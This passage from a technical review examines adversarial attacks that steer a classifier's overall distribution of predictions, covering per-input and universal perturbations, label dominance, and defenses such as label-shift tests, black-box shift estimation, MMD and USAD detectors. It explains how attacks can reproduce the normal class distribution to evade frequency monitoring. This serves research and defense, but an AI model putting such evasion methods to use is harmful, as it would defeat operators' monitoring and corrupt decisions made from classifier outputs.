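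2(1 − 1/k)ᵏ / k

For 12 classes this is 0.059, and the largest difference averages about 0.18. The attack at ε = 0.05 therefore removed roughly half of the original error, or more where the errors were well below the reported limits. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that they can closely approximate any distribution. That conclusion is generous at this budget, since a largest difference of 0.09 could mean that a class with a target share of 26 percent got only 17 percent. The approximation became more accurate as the budget grew.

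No method could have matched random targets closely at the smallest budget, which allows an attack to change only 3.9 percent of predictions. Random targets lie 0.35 from uniform on average in total variation, and the attack can close at most 0.039 of that distance, so the average error had to stay above 0.31. The same budget gave the best match for the uniform target, so a tester should report the score of the unaltered predictions alongside that of the attack.

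### Separating noise from limited reach

Part of any difference between q and q̂ is chance. If the attack assigns inputs to a class with probability s, the class's share among n test inputs has a standard error of about

√(s(1 − s) / n)

With 6,000 test recordings and a share of 1/12, the standard error is 0.0036. The largest of 12 errors of that size averages about 0.007. The standard error is larger for bigger classes, but it is only 0.0057 at a share of 26 percent. An error of 0.09 is therefore at least 15 standard errors, and more test recordings would not remove it. The sample used to compute T also adds noise, but with 500 recordings per class this should be of a similar size.

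A tester with less data could mistake sampling noise for a failed attack. With 600 test inputs, the standard error for a share of 1/12 is 0.011, and the largest error across the classes would be about 0.02 from chance alone.

The errors in the speech experiments must come mostly from limited reach, because all four methods would produce q exactly, apart from noise, if every recording could reach every class. Limited reach can either make the target impossible under any plan or cause rescaling to distort the plan for a target that was possible.

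A rough calculation suggests that the second effect was larger. At ε = 0.05, DeepFool could not move 12.5 percent of the recordings. If these were spread evenly, about 1 percent of all recordings would be stuck in each class. Random targets sometimes assign less than that to a class, but the combined shortfall averages only about 0.7 percentage points. Upper limits on single classes rarely mattered either, since the strict form of Method 2, which respects them, had a solution in 99.9 percent of trials. Limits on groups of classes could add to the error. But a mean difference of 0.03 corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.18, or 18 percentage points, and impossible targets probably explain only a small part of that.

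If this is right, better planning could reduce much of the error without a stronger attack. The obvious candidate is Method 4, if it uses the true reachable sets, aims for the possible distribution closest to q, and applies separate probabilities for each set when the attack runs. To check, a tester would compare q̂ with that closest distribution as well as with q. The distance from q̂ to the closest distribution measures the error caused by the plan, and the distance from q to the closest distribution measures the error the attack could not have avoided.

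### How loud the alterations were

Vadillo and colleagues measured loudness by comparing the peak of the alteration v with the peak of the original recording x:

dB = 20 log₁₀(max |v|) − 20 log₁₀(max |x|)

A lower number means a quieter alteration, and each 20-decibel drop makes its peak ten times smaller relative to the recording's. The average was −80.7 dB at the smallest budget, −65.6 dB at ε = 0.01, −58.3 dB at 0.05 and −54.6 dB at 0.15. At 0.05, the alteration's peak was about 1/820 of the recording's. Earlier audio studies accepted −32 dB, a ratio of 1/40.

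The largest budget is 300 times the smallest. If the alterations had grown in proportion, they would have increased by about 50 decibels, but they increased by only 26 decibels. DeepFool stops once a recording crosses into the target class, which means many recordings needed much less alteration than the larger budgets allow.

This measure compares only two peaks, so it does not depend on how long the alteration lasts or whether it falls in a pause, where a listener would notice it more easily. Vadillo and colleagues published a random sample of their altered recordings, so readers can listen for themselves. The large margin below −32 dB makes it plausible that few people would notice the changes, but a listening test would be better evidence.

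### Other attacks and smaller samples

The methods ranked in the same order when Vadillo and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment, replacing DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack. For each attack, they chose budgets that covered a representative range of fooling rates. Method 3 was always the most accurate and Method 1 the least, and Method 3 again fooled fewer recordings than the others.

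Even Method 1 was highly effective with projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack, the two attacks that reached most classes. An adversary with a strong attack can therefore skip measuring reach without losing much accuracy.

The finding that 50 recordings per class are nearly enough comes from a test with DeepFool at ε = 0.01. In that test, a plan based on 600 recordings still worked well on a much larger set.

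The test left out Method 4, which has the most to estimate and might need more data. Method 1 can't show the effect of sample size because it uses only the original class distribution. The finding is therefore based on Methods 2 and 3.

It makes sense that a small sample would be enough, because each final share combines contributions from all 12 original classes, and their errors partly cancel. With 50 recordings, the error in each contribution is typically 7 points. If these errors are independent, the error in the final share is about 2 points. With only two or three classes, the errors would cancel less.

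### How far the results carry

No independent replication or direct extension of these experiments appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026. *Almost for Free* lists the classes its untargeted attack produced, but the attack does not control them. The evidence for controlling a class distribution therefore comes from one research group, which worked mainly on speech and secondarily on tweets. Other recent work can at least indicate whether the group's assumptions hold elsewhere.

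One concern is that the network is small. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, attacked a transformer, a larger and newer kind of network, that classifies 35 spoken words with 98.4 percent accuracy. They compared three standard attacks with three that train a second network, called a generator, to produce the alteration in a single pass. The fourth column below is 100 minus the other two percentages.

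| Targeted attack | Reached the target | Kept the original label | Ended elsewhere | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 3.6% | 93.5% | 2.9% | 0.95 |
| Projected gradient descent | 12.6% | 85.8% | 1.6% | 2.49 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 66.2% | 32.7% | 1.1% | 13.27 |
| FAPG (generator) | 80.8% | 3.5% | 15.7% | 0.015 |
| CGAN (generator) | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.016 |
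| Their own generator | 77.7% | 3.3% | 19.0% | 0.007 |

In the first two rows, the attacks had much less control over this network than over the small one, probably more because the attacks were weak than because the network is robust. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran projected gradient descent for only ten steps, each as large as the whole budget of 0.01, so it had little chance to refine its search. Carlini and Wagner's attack did far better with 50 steps. Still, the low figures show that the dense reach in the original experiments depends on the attack's settings.

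The generators are useful for this kind of attack because they are fast. To find which wrong words the attack can make the classifier output for one recording, a tester has to try all 34, which would take about seven and a half minutes with Carlini and Wagner's attack and a quarter of a second with the fastest generator. That generator limits how much a compressed version of the recording changes rather than how much the waveform changes, so its success rate does not correspond to any ε in Vadillo and colleagues' experiments.

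About 19 percent of its outputs also ended up in neither the original class nor the target class. Most of these would count towards the fooling rate, even though they add unplanned predictions to other classes. An adversary who can check the prediction before submitting a recording can discard these outputs and try again, but otherwise the result will miss the target distribution by more than the fooling rate suggests.

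The evidence for images is more favourable to the adversary. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* examined every pair of original and target classes on three image datasets and found that attacks could reach the target in practice for all of them. It measured the distortion needed for 90 percent of attacks to succeed, using the most robust network for each dataset and image size. After conversion to ℓ2 distance, targeted attacks needed about 1.5 to 2 times the distortion of an untargeted attack for an average target class, and about 1.7 to 2.5 times for the hardest class.

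An adversary who can easily fool an image classifier can therefore probably choose among its classes with a moderately larger budget. However, the attacks had no tight limit on distortion, so the finding does not show that every class is reachable when the budget is small enough to keep the change invisible. The study also did not test attacks that aim for a target distribution.

The assumption of balanced classes does not match the speech training data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) uses a 12-class version of the dataset in which unknown words make up 53,534 of the 85,511 training recordings, or 63 percent, while silence makes up less than 1 percent. Its test set has about 400 recordings of each class. If a deployed classifier received recordings in the same proportions as the training set, an attack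 that preserved those proportions could change at most 75 percent of predictions, by the limit for a dominant class, so the 95 percent measured on balanced data would be impossible.

The network in the same work, a ResNet50 with about 24 million parameters, classifies 94.6 percent of unaltered test recordings correctly. The shares of predicted classes can therefore differ from the true shares by at most 5.4 percentage points in total variation. Applying the same transition matrix to two starting distributions never increases the distance between them, so assuming perfect classification adds at most 5.4 points of error to the final class distribution. This is modest next to the 18 points possible at ε = 0.05, and a tester can avoid it by using predicted classes throughout.

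Vadillo and colleagues also took their 12,000 recordings from the dataset's training set. Networks tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, so new recordings may be somewhat easier to move to another class. New recordings may also have different reachable sets. Splitting the recordings into halves cannot reveal these differences, because both halves came from the training set. A tester evaluating a deployed classifier should both compute T and check the result on recordings the network has never seen.

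## Using one perturbation for every input

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each input, and often one for each wrong class. At the speed that Bhattacharya and colleagues measured for Carlini and Wagner's attack, trying 11 wrong classes would take more than two minutes for one second of speech, which is too slow for an adversary altering a live stream.

A universal perturbation is one fixed change, v, that the adversary computes in advance and adds to every input, so attacking each input takes only one addition. But the adversary gives up control, because the same v has to work on every input and the usual method for finding v does not specify which wrong classes the classifier should output.

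### How to build a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the original method. It starts from v = 0 and goes through a sample of images one at a time. If v already changes the predicted class of an image xᵢ, the method skips that image. Otherwise, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change Δvᵢ that takes xᵢ + v across the nearest class boundary, and then updates v:

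v ← P(v + Δvᵢ)

Here P brings the sum back inside the perturbation budget. The method makes several passes through the sample and stops when v fools the classifier on a chosen share of it.

The perturbations, computed from 10,000 sample images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, fooled their target networks on 77.8 percent (VGG-19) to 93.7 percent (VGG-F) of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs. The one built for VGG-19 also fooled each of five other networks on at least 53 percent of the images.

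Speech seems harder to attack this way. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano adapted the method to a 12-class spoken-command network in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). Ten universal perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 fooled 37.9 percent of test recordings on average, and the best fooled 46.3 percent. With the same budget, the per-input attacks in the 2023 experiments could change the prediction for 92.5 percent. The comparison is rough because the recordings differed, but using a single perturbation apparently cuts the fooling rate by more than half.

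### Label dominance

Universal perturbations tend to send most inputs to a few classes, even though they are not built to do this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed this when they drew a graph of GoogLeNet's errors, with one node per label and an arrow from class i to class j wherever the perturbation changed the prediction for most images of class i to j. The graph split into separate pieces, and within each piece most arrows pointed to the same label, which they called a dominant label. Each arrow shows only where most of a class went, so the graph does not give each label's share of all predictions.

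Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) measured those shares in *FG-UAP*. Their "feature-gathering" attack optimizes v to turn the network's last internal representation of an image as far as possible from its original direction. The attack has no target class. The table gives the fooling rate and the percentage of all predictions that went to the most frequent classes. Without an attack, each of the 1,000 classes would get about 0.1 percent.

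| Network | Fooling rate | Top class | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8 | 35.2 | 53.7 | 60.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| VGG16 | 98.5 | 93.3 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| VGG19 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| ResNet50 | 96.2 | 51.2 | 82.8 | 91.6 |
| ResNet152 | 95.6 | 86.4 | 91.5 | 93.2 |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5 | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| DeiT-S | 83.5 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 74.1 |
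| DeiT-B | 85.6 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 81.1 |

The three DeiT models are vision transformers, unlike the other six, so label dominance is not limited to convolutional networks. However, a high fooling rate does not require extreme dominance. AlexNet had the same fooling rate as VGG19, but its top class received only about a third of predictions.

In the speech experiments, *left* or *unknown* dominated under nine of the ten perturbations, and *up* under the other. Vadillo and colleagues then changed the method so that it ignored the boundaries of *left*, and *unknown* dominated in nine cases out of ten. When they excluded both *left* and *unknown*, *up* dominated seven times, *right* twice and *go* once. The average fooling rate fell from 37.9 to 34.9 and then to 33.8 percent. So an adversary can rule out a dominant class with only a small drop in the fooling rate, but another class becomes dominant.

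### Why a few classes absorb the rest

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Vadillo and colleagues tested the idea on speech by classifying a million random waveforms. The network assigned every one to *silence*, which was never a dominant label. This is good evidence against the hypothesis for the input space as a whole. But random waveforms are loud noise, very unlike speech, so a dominant label such as *left* could still occupy a large region close to real recordings.

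Another explanation is that the class boundaries near different inputs face in similar directions, so one perturbation moves many inputs across them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier on each of many images, then extracted the 100 directions that these perturbations had most in common. A random combination of those directions fooled the classifier on nearly 38 percent of new images, compared with 10 percent for a random perturbation of the same size. This helps explain why universal perturbations exist, but not why the inputs end up in the same class.

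In the speech experiments, Vadillo and colleagues found no shared directions in the raw waveforms, but they did find them in the MFCCs, a compact description of a sound's frequencies that the network computes from the waveform. On average, each of the 50 most important directions fooled 56.3 percent of recordings. For 84 percent of these directions, *left* and *unknown* together received more than half of the misclassified recordings, compared with 32 percent for control directions extracted from random noise. The shared directions therefore lead mainly to the dominant classes. However, the test altered the MFCCs directly, and a small change to the audio may not be able to produce the same alteration.

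A third explanation is that the perturbation is itself a feature, a faint pattern to which the network responds more strongly than to the image. *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) found that a network's output for a perturbed image correlates strongly with its output for the perturbation alone and only weakly with its output for the original image. In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) examined the representations in each part of VGG19. The perturbed image's representation resembled that of the original image in the early layers, but resembled that of the perturbation by the last convolutional layers. The results in *FG-UAP* also fit this explanation, because the top class in all nine networks was the one the network assigned to the perturbation alone.

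Vadillo and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. Without using any recordings, they searched for quiet sounds that the network would confidently assign to a chosen class. Added to real speech, these sounds behaved like universal perturbations, and when they fooled the network, it assigned between 83 and 96 percent of the recordings to the chosen class. Sounds made for *left* fooled the network on 32.6 percent of recordings and those for *unknown* on 30.3 percent, while the rates for the other ten classes ranged from 16.9 to 25.5 percent. The network seems to be most sensitive to patterns of the two classes that already dominate.

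People can recognise dog heads and birds in magnified universal perturbations, but these patterns are not necessarily the ones that define the class in real data. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, added perturbations aimed at random classes to images from a ten-class dataset, relabelled each image with its target class, and trained new networks on the result. Because the targets were random, the perturbation was the only clue to the label. Networks trained on per-input perturbations classified up to 74.5 percent of ordinary images correctly, while those trained on universal perturbations reached only 23.2 percent, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Universal perturbations thus carry some real information about the class, but much less than per-input ones.

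*FG-UAP* offers a fourth explanation, based on neural collapse. Late in training, a network's last internal representations of images from one class cluster tightly around their average, so a change that makes the network misclassify one image of a class tends to work on the rest. In support, Ye and colleagues found that building perturbations from one image per class instead of 50 lowered the fooling rate by less than one percentage point in all six convolutional networks.

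But within-class similarity cannot be the full explanation. In another of their tests, perturbations built from 32 images fooled between 87.9 and 97.2 percent of images, although at least 968 of the 1,000 classes had no image in the sample. Different classes must also have something in common, as the explanations based on directions and features propose. Neural collapse also doesn't explain why different classes end up at the same label. Ye and colleagues report that the bunching becomes stronger after the attack, but they grouped the attacked images by predicted class, so this result partly restates the dominance they set out to explain.

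The explanations based on directions and features are compatible, and may describe the same thing in different terms. Neither fully predicts which class will dominate. For VGG19, the attack in *Dominant Patterns* sent 93 percent of images to "common iguana", while the one in *FG-UAP* sent 93 percent to "brain coral". For VGG16, the dominant class was "sock", "church" or "brain coral", depending on the attack and the images used to build it. For ResNet152, it was "theater curtain" every time. A network seems to have several candidate classes, with the details of the attack determining which one dominates, so a tester can't assume that the dominant class of one universal perturbation is a fixed property of the network.

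### How much control adversaries have gained

The simplest improvement is to choose which class dominates. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, did this by replacing DeepFool in the original loop with the targeted fast gradient sign method. Ye and colleagues used a targeted version of the feature-gathering attack on VGG16 and tested ten randomly chosen target classes, sending between 72.7 and 83.7 percent of images to the target each time. Brain coral, the class that dominated without a target, reached 93.7 percent. This kind of control still puts most images in one class.

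Class-wise methods use one perturbation for each original class. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) calculates these perturbations from the network's weights, without training images, and reports fooling rates of 34 to 51 percent on ImageNet. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) argues that they cannot serve as an attack, because the adversary does not know an input's true class and so cannot pick the right perturbation. This is too strong, since an adversary who can run the classifier on the unaltered input learns its predicted class, which is what matters for the class distribution.

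A class-wise perturbation also fools the classifier on many inputs from other classes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, tried to prevent this with class-discriminative perturbations, which are meant to fool the classifier only on chosen classes. They draw half of each training batch from the chosen classes and half from the rest. One loss term penalises correct answers on the first half, and another penalises changed answers on the second. The second term is essential because, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a perturbation trained only on five chosen classes cut accuracy by 63 percentage points on those classes and by 54 on the other 95.

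*Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added control over which wrong class the chosen inputs receive, which class-discriminative perturbations lack. A double-targeted perturbation is meant to send one source class to one "sink" class and leave the classifier's other predictions unchanged. In one case on German traffic signs, it sent every "end of previous limitation" sign to "end of no passing", along with only 1.1 percent of other signs. On ImageNet, it sent about 75 percent of the source class to the sink, along with about 16 percent of all other images.

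The class distribution depends on numbers of inputs, and the other classes contain far more of them, so a gap of 75 to 16 is less selective than it looks. The table converts the published rates into percentage points of all images, assuming all classes are equally common. The effect is lost accuracy for class-discriminative perturbations and movement into the sink class for double-targeted ones.

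| Attack | Classes chosen | Effect within chosen classes | Effect within other classes | Points from chosen classes | Points from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-discriminative, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 10 | 81% | 10% | 41 | 5 |
| Class-discriminative, CIFAR-100 | 5 of 100 | 49% | 17% | 2.5 | 16 |
| Double-targeted, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 80% | 22% | 8 | 20 |
| Double-targeted, ImageNet | 1 of 1,000 | 75% | 16% | 0.08 | 16 |

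In the last three rows, most of the effect comes from classes that the adversary meant to leave alone. On ImageNet, the sink class grows from 0.1 to about 16 percent of predictions, and planned moves account for only about one in 200 of the predictions it gains. An adversary can reduce this spill-over by giving the second loss term more weight. In one ImageNet test, doubling the weight reduced the spill-over from 21.4 to 9.0 percent, while the planned moves fell only from 94 to 90 percent. At ten times the original weight, both almost disappeared.

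Benz and colleagues also sent three source classes to one sink on ImageNet. Across three of the networks, 67 to 70 percent of the source images moved, as did 26 to 29 percent of images from other classes. They report only "limited success" in preliminary results for several sources and several sinks.

### From one sink to a target distribution

A full target distribution needs many sources and many sinks, with chosen proportions between them. Vadillo and colleagues left this to future work in their 2023 paper, which proposes a single universal perturbation that both fools the classifier and produces q. They also suggest training a generative network to do both at once.

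Using a single perturbation v makes the class proportions hard to set. A per-input attack can split a class by drawing each input's target at random from the transition matrix, but a fixed v splits a class only if its inputs respond differently to the same change. Most strong universal perturbations suppress those differences because they make the network's output depend more on v than on the input. AlexNet is an encouraging exception for the adversary. One perturbation fooled nearly every image and still left about 40 percent of predictions outside the top five classes, although nobody chose how those predictions were spread.

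An adversary who only wants speed could instead prepare one targeted universal perturbation for each class. For each input, they would run the classifier once, draw a target from the row of T for the predicted class, and add the matching perturbation. Spill-over would no longer matter, because the adversary would add each perturbation only to the inputs selected for it. When Benz and colleagues removed the loss term that protects other classes, their CIFAR-10 perturbations sent nearly all source images and 98.7 percent of the others to the sink. These success rates suggest that ten perturbations that strong could follow almost any transition matrix, but the attack is untested. Their budget of 15/255 is also nearly twice the usual 8/255.

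The same library would do much worse on the speech network. Vadillo and colleagues made sounds for each class, and the ones that worked best on *stop* recordings, those for *up*, fooled the network on 26 percent of them on average. About three quarters of *stop* recordings would therefore keep their label whatever T specified, so the attack could not produce a class distribution in which *stop* is rare.

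A library also requires the adversary to change the perturbation between inputs, which is impractical with a printed patch. Benz and colleagues made double-targeted patches for three pairs of objects. With these patches, the classifier assigned 80 to 96 percent of source images to the sink class, but also 42 to 45 percent of all other images.

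## What monitoring predicted class frequencies can detect

The operator of a classifier can count how often it predicts each class without knowing any true labels, and many attacks change these counts obviously. For example, the feature-gathering attack sent 93 percent of VGG16's predictions to one class. If a network normally predicts each of its 1,000 classes equally often, three predictions in a row are the same class about once in a million times. Under that attack, they are the same class about 80 percent of the time.

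Attacks that compute a new perturbation for each input also change the predicted class frequencies. Vadillo and colleagues ran four standard attacks on their speech classifier without controlling the class distribution, and the distribution changed considerably. They add that different attacks can produce similar distributions, which could help a defender recognise that an attack is under way.

### Comparing recent predictions with a reference set

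A label-shift test compares the class distribution of recent predictions with that of a reference set of inputs the operator trusts. Label shift is a change in how common the classes are while the inputs within each class stay the same, such as a rise in flu cases with the usual symptoms.

One such test, which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, include in a comparison of methods, is Pearson's chi-squared test. For each class i, the operator takes the difference between the observed count Oᵢ and the count Eᵢ expected from the reference set, and calculates

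X² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

The operator then picks a threshold that X² would exceed by chance in a small share of tests, commonly 5 percent. For 12 classes, the 5 percent threshold is 19.7.

Suppose that 12 classes are equally common and that one class's share rises by 0.05, from 8.3 to 13.3 percent, while the other 11 shrink equally. With 500 predictions, the operator expects 41.7 in each class. The larger class gets 66.7 on average and each of the others gets 39.4. These differences add 16.4 to X², and random variation adds about 11 more, so X² averages about 27. It varies a lot from one sample to the next, so 500 predictions give the operator only about an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

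Halving the change quadruples the number of predictions the operator needs:

| Rise in one class's share | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 130 |
| 0.05 | 510 |
| 0.025 | 2,050 |
| 0.01 | 12,800 |

If the adversary controls a tenth of the traffic, every change in the observed class shares is a tenth as large, and the operator needs 100 times as many predictions to detect it. Detecting a rise of 0.05 in a class's share of predictions on the altered inputs then takes about 51,000 predictions.

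The table's figures are for an operator who knows the normal distribution exactly. In practice, the operator estimates it from the reference set, which adds noise. With 6,000 reference predictions, detecting a rise of 0.05 takes about 590 recent predictions instead of 510. If the two sets are the same size, each needs about 1,300 predictions.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An operator who tests every hour at the 5 percent level gets about 36 false alarms a month. A level of 0.1 percent reduces this to less than one, but the operator then needs about 940 predictions to detect the same change with the same reliability.

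These calculations all assume that predictions are independent. Consecutive inputs are often related, such as frames from one video, and 500 predictions on related inputs provide less information than 500 independent ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave streams of related inputs to future work.

### Estimating the true class shares

The counts do not directly give the true class shares, because the classifier makes mistakes. Black-box shift estimation (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*) corrects for these mistakes. It needs the classifier's predictions but not its parameters.

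The operator first uses labelled reference data to build a confusion matrix C, in which Cᵢⱼ is the probability that the classifier predicts class i for an input whose true class is j. If s is the list of true class shares and m the list of predicted shares, then

m = Cs, and therefore s = C⁻¹m

Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier that normally flags 0.1 percent of patients, but flags 5 percent in one week in January. Suppose that, on the reference data, it flags 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 0.02 percent of the others. If a share v of patients has pneumonia, the classifier flags a share 0.8v + 0.0002(1 − v) of all patients. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives v = 6.2 percent, so more patients have pneumonia than the classifier flags.

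The method depends on three conditions:

- The inputs within each class stay the same, so that C still describes the classifier's mistakes.
- The reference data contain every class that occurs in the new data.
- C has an inverse. It has none if, for example, the classifier cannot distinguish two classes at all, because different true shares then produce the same predictions.

The classifier need not be accurate, but the estimate gets noisier as C gets closer to having no inverse. Under these conditions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the predicted shares change if and only if the true shares do. They tested this on handwritten digits by removing some of the 5s. Comparing predictions detected the change more reliably than a test on the images themselves, and almost as reliably as comparing the true labels would have.

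An adversarial attack breaks the first condition. An altered recording of *yes* is still a recording of *yes*, but the classifier no longer treats it like the ones in the reference set. If the true rate of pneumonia stays at 0.1 percent, but an adversary alters enough X-rays of healthy patients to make the classifier flag 5 percent of all patients, the method again estimates that 6.2 percent have pneumonia. An operator cannot distinguish this attack from a real outbreak using the counts alone, because they are the same in both cases, and correcting the model for the supposed outbreak would make matters worse.

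Sometimes the estimated class frequencies are impossible. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. It should flag between 10 and 90 percent of all patients, whatever the true rate of illness. If it flags 95 percent of a large group, the estimated rate of illness is 106 percent, so the inputs within the classes must have changed. This check is weakest for accurate classifiers, because they can produce almost any predicted frequencies without such a change.

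### When the attack reproduces the normal distribution

If the adversary's target distribution q equals the normal distribution p, a frequency test cannot detect the attack. At the 5 percent level, it raises an alarm in 5 percent of tests with or without an attack, and collecting more predictions does not help. Black-box shift estimation returns the usual class shares, even if most of the predictions are wrong. Class counts protect the operator only when p is heavily imbalanced, because matching p then limits how many predictions the adversary can change.

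Real attacks rarely match p exactly, because the attacker cannot push some inputs into the class that the plan assigns them. If six of 12 equally common classes end up half a percentage point too large and the other six half a point too small, the operator can detect this with about 4,700 predictions. Long periods are therefore worth testing as well as short ones, which give an earlier warning of large changes.

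Vadillo and colleagues tested their attack against a label-shift detector in the tweet-emotion experiment. They chose a source distribution for the unaltered tweets and drew 1,000 target distributions at random. For each target, they computed a transition matrix from one set of tweets and attacked a separate set. They ran the detector on progressively larger batches of the attacked tweets to see whether the predicted class frequencies differed significantly from the source distribution. They also measured how close each batch's predicted class frequencies came to the target.

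The published article by Vadillo and colleagues reports that their attacks could evade label-shift detectors. Batch size matters when interpreting this result, because if the target distribution differs from the source distribution, a frequency test will detect the difference once enough predictions accumulate. Such an attack can only delay the alarm. An attack can escape the test indefinitely only if it reproduces the source distribution. In either case, the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that the predictions are correct.

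Vadillo and colleagues point out that matching the class frequencies does not make any single altered input harder to detect. A defender can therefore still find the attack by examining more than the frequencies.

### Testing scores, inputs and hidden representations

The simplest addition to monitoring class frequencies is to compare the softmax outputs, which the classifier already computes. Two sets of predictions can have the same class counts but very different confidence. For example, DeepFool stops as soon as an input crosses into the target class, which often leaves that class only slightly more probable than the next.

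Rabanser and colleagues compared each class's softmax output with its values on the reference data, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With k classes, they raised an alarm if any test was significant at 5 percent divided by k, to allow for the number of tests. They tried this on two image datasets, applying many kinds of change, including noise, rotation, missing classes and the fast gradient sign method. The table shows the share of changes they detected.

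| Number of recent inputs | Class counts | Softmax outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% |
| 100 | 22% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 79% |

For the fast gradient sign method alone, the softmax test detected 43 percent of cases with 100 inputs and 83 percent with 1,000. But Rabanser and colleagues say they do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks. Any summary of the inputs can stay the same while the inputs change.

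A two-sample test can also compare the inputs directly. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar inputs are within and between two sets:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random inputs from the reference set, y and y′ are random recent inputs, and k is a similarity measure that decreases as two inputs get further apart. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel.

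Grosse and colleagues counted an attack as confidently detected if all 200 repetitions of the test rejected the altered inputs. For most combinations of attack and dataset, 50 altered inputs were enough. Detecting one attack on a neural network for handwritten digits required 100. Another attack, which fooled a decision tree by changing one pixel on average, went undetected even with 500.

They also ran the test separately within each predicted class, which reduced the number of inputs needed to detect the fast gradient sign method from 50 to 10 on a medical dataset but left it at 50 for the digits. This grouping suits an attack that preserves the class distribution. The classifier may predict *stop* as often as before, but many of the recordings it labels *stop* are now altered recordings of other words. Comparing them with reference recordings that received the same label tests whether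 the inputs given that label have changed, as they do under this attack.

A significant difference does not prove an attack. On the digits, unaltered images had an average discrepancy of 0.105 from the training images. A faint version of the fast gradient sign method raised it to 0.281, but mirroring the images raised it to 0.306.

More recent tests use the network's hidden representations and need fewer inputs. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that the MMD mainly detects a change in the average representation, while attacks often change how the representations vary. Their method combines two measurements. The first compares the spread of the representations in the two sets:

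(V_reference − V_recent)², where V = 1 − the average similarity between two different inputs

The second adds small random noise to each input several times and measures how much its representation varies. Adversarial examples often lie close to a class boundary, so their representations tend to be less stable than those of ordinary inputs. To set the threshold, USAD repeatedly pools the reference and recent inputs and splits them at random. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95 percent of the differences between random splits, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent.

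Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 images altered by projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In batches of ten images, all of them altered, USAD detected every batch. SAMMD, an earlier method based on the MMD, detected 29 percent, and the best of the other older methods detected 75 percent. The next table shows the share of 50-image batches that raised an alarm when only some of the images were altered.

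| Altered images out of 50 | SAMMD | Spread measurement alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 78% | 35% |
| 0 | 4% | 6% | 4% |

When only a fifth of the images were altered, USAD was much less reliable, and measuring the spread alone worked better. As with the frequency test, an adversary with a small share of the traffic is therefore hard to detect in small batches. USAD can also raise an alarm for a harmless change, such as a new camera, if it affects the representations much as an attack would.

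These tests do not depend on class counts, so they should keep much of their power against an attack that preserves the class distribution. But neither Grosse and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tried such an attack. Hidden representations differ strongly between classes, so part of USAD's measured power could come from changes in the mix of predicted classes. Running the test within each predicted class would remove that influence but require more inputs.

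*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account, have defeated some of these tests too. Against one such attack, USAD still detected 82 percent of batches of 10 images and 99.8 percent of batches of 20.

### Agreement in summary statistics

A study in particle physics shows that statistical checks can miss many wrong predictions. Physicists train classifiers on simulated particle collisions, so they check the simulation against real data, usually by comparing the distribution of each measured feature and the correlations between pairs of features. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) altered simulated collisions to change the classifier's predictions while keeping these statistics almost the same. They wanted to know how much error the usual checks could miss, and were not concerned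 with security.

One classifier used 30 features to separate collisions that produced a Higgs boson from background events. In ten runs, each with a newly trained network, the attack changed 89 percent of predictions on average. It barely changed the feature distributions. The average Jensen–Shannon distance between the original and altered distributions stayed below 0.02 in nine of the ten runs, on a scale from zero for identical distributions to a maximum of one. On a second task with 87 features, the attack changed 67.5 percent of predictions, with an average distance of 0.045.

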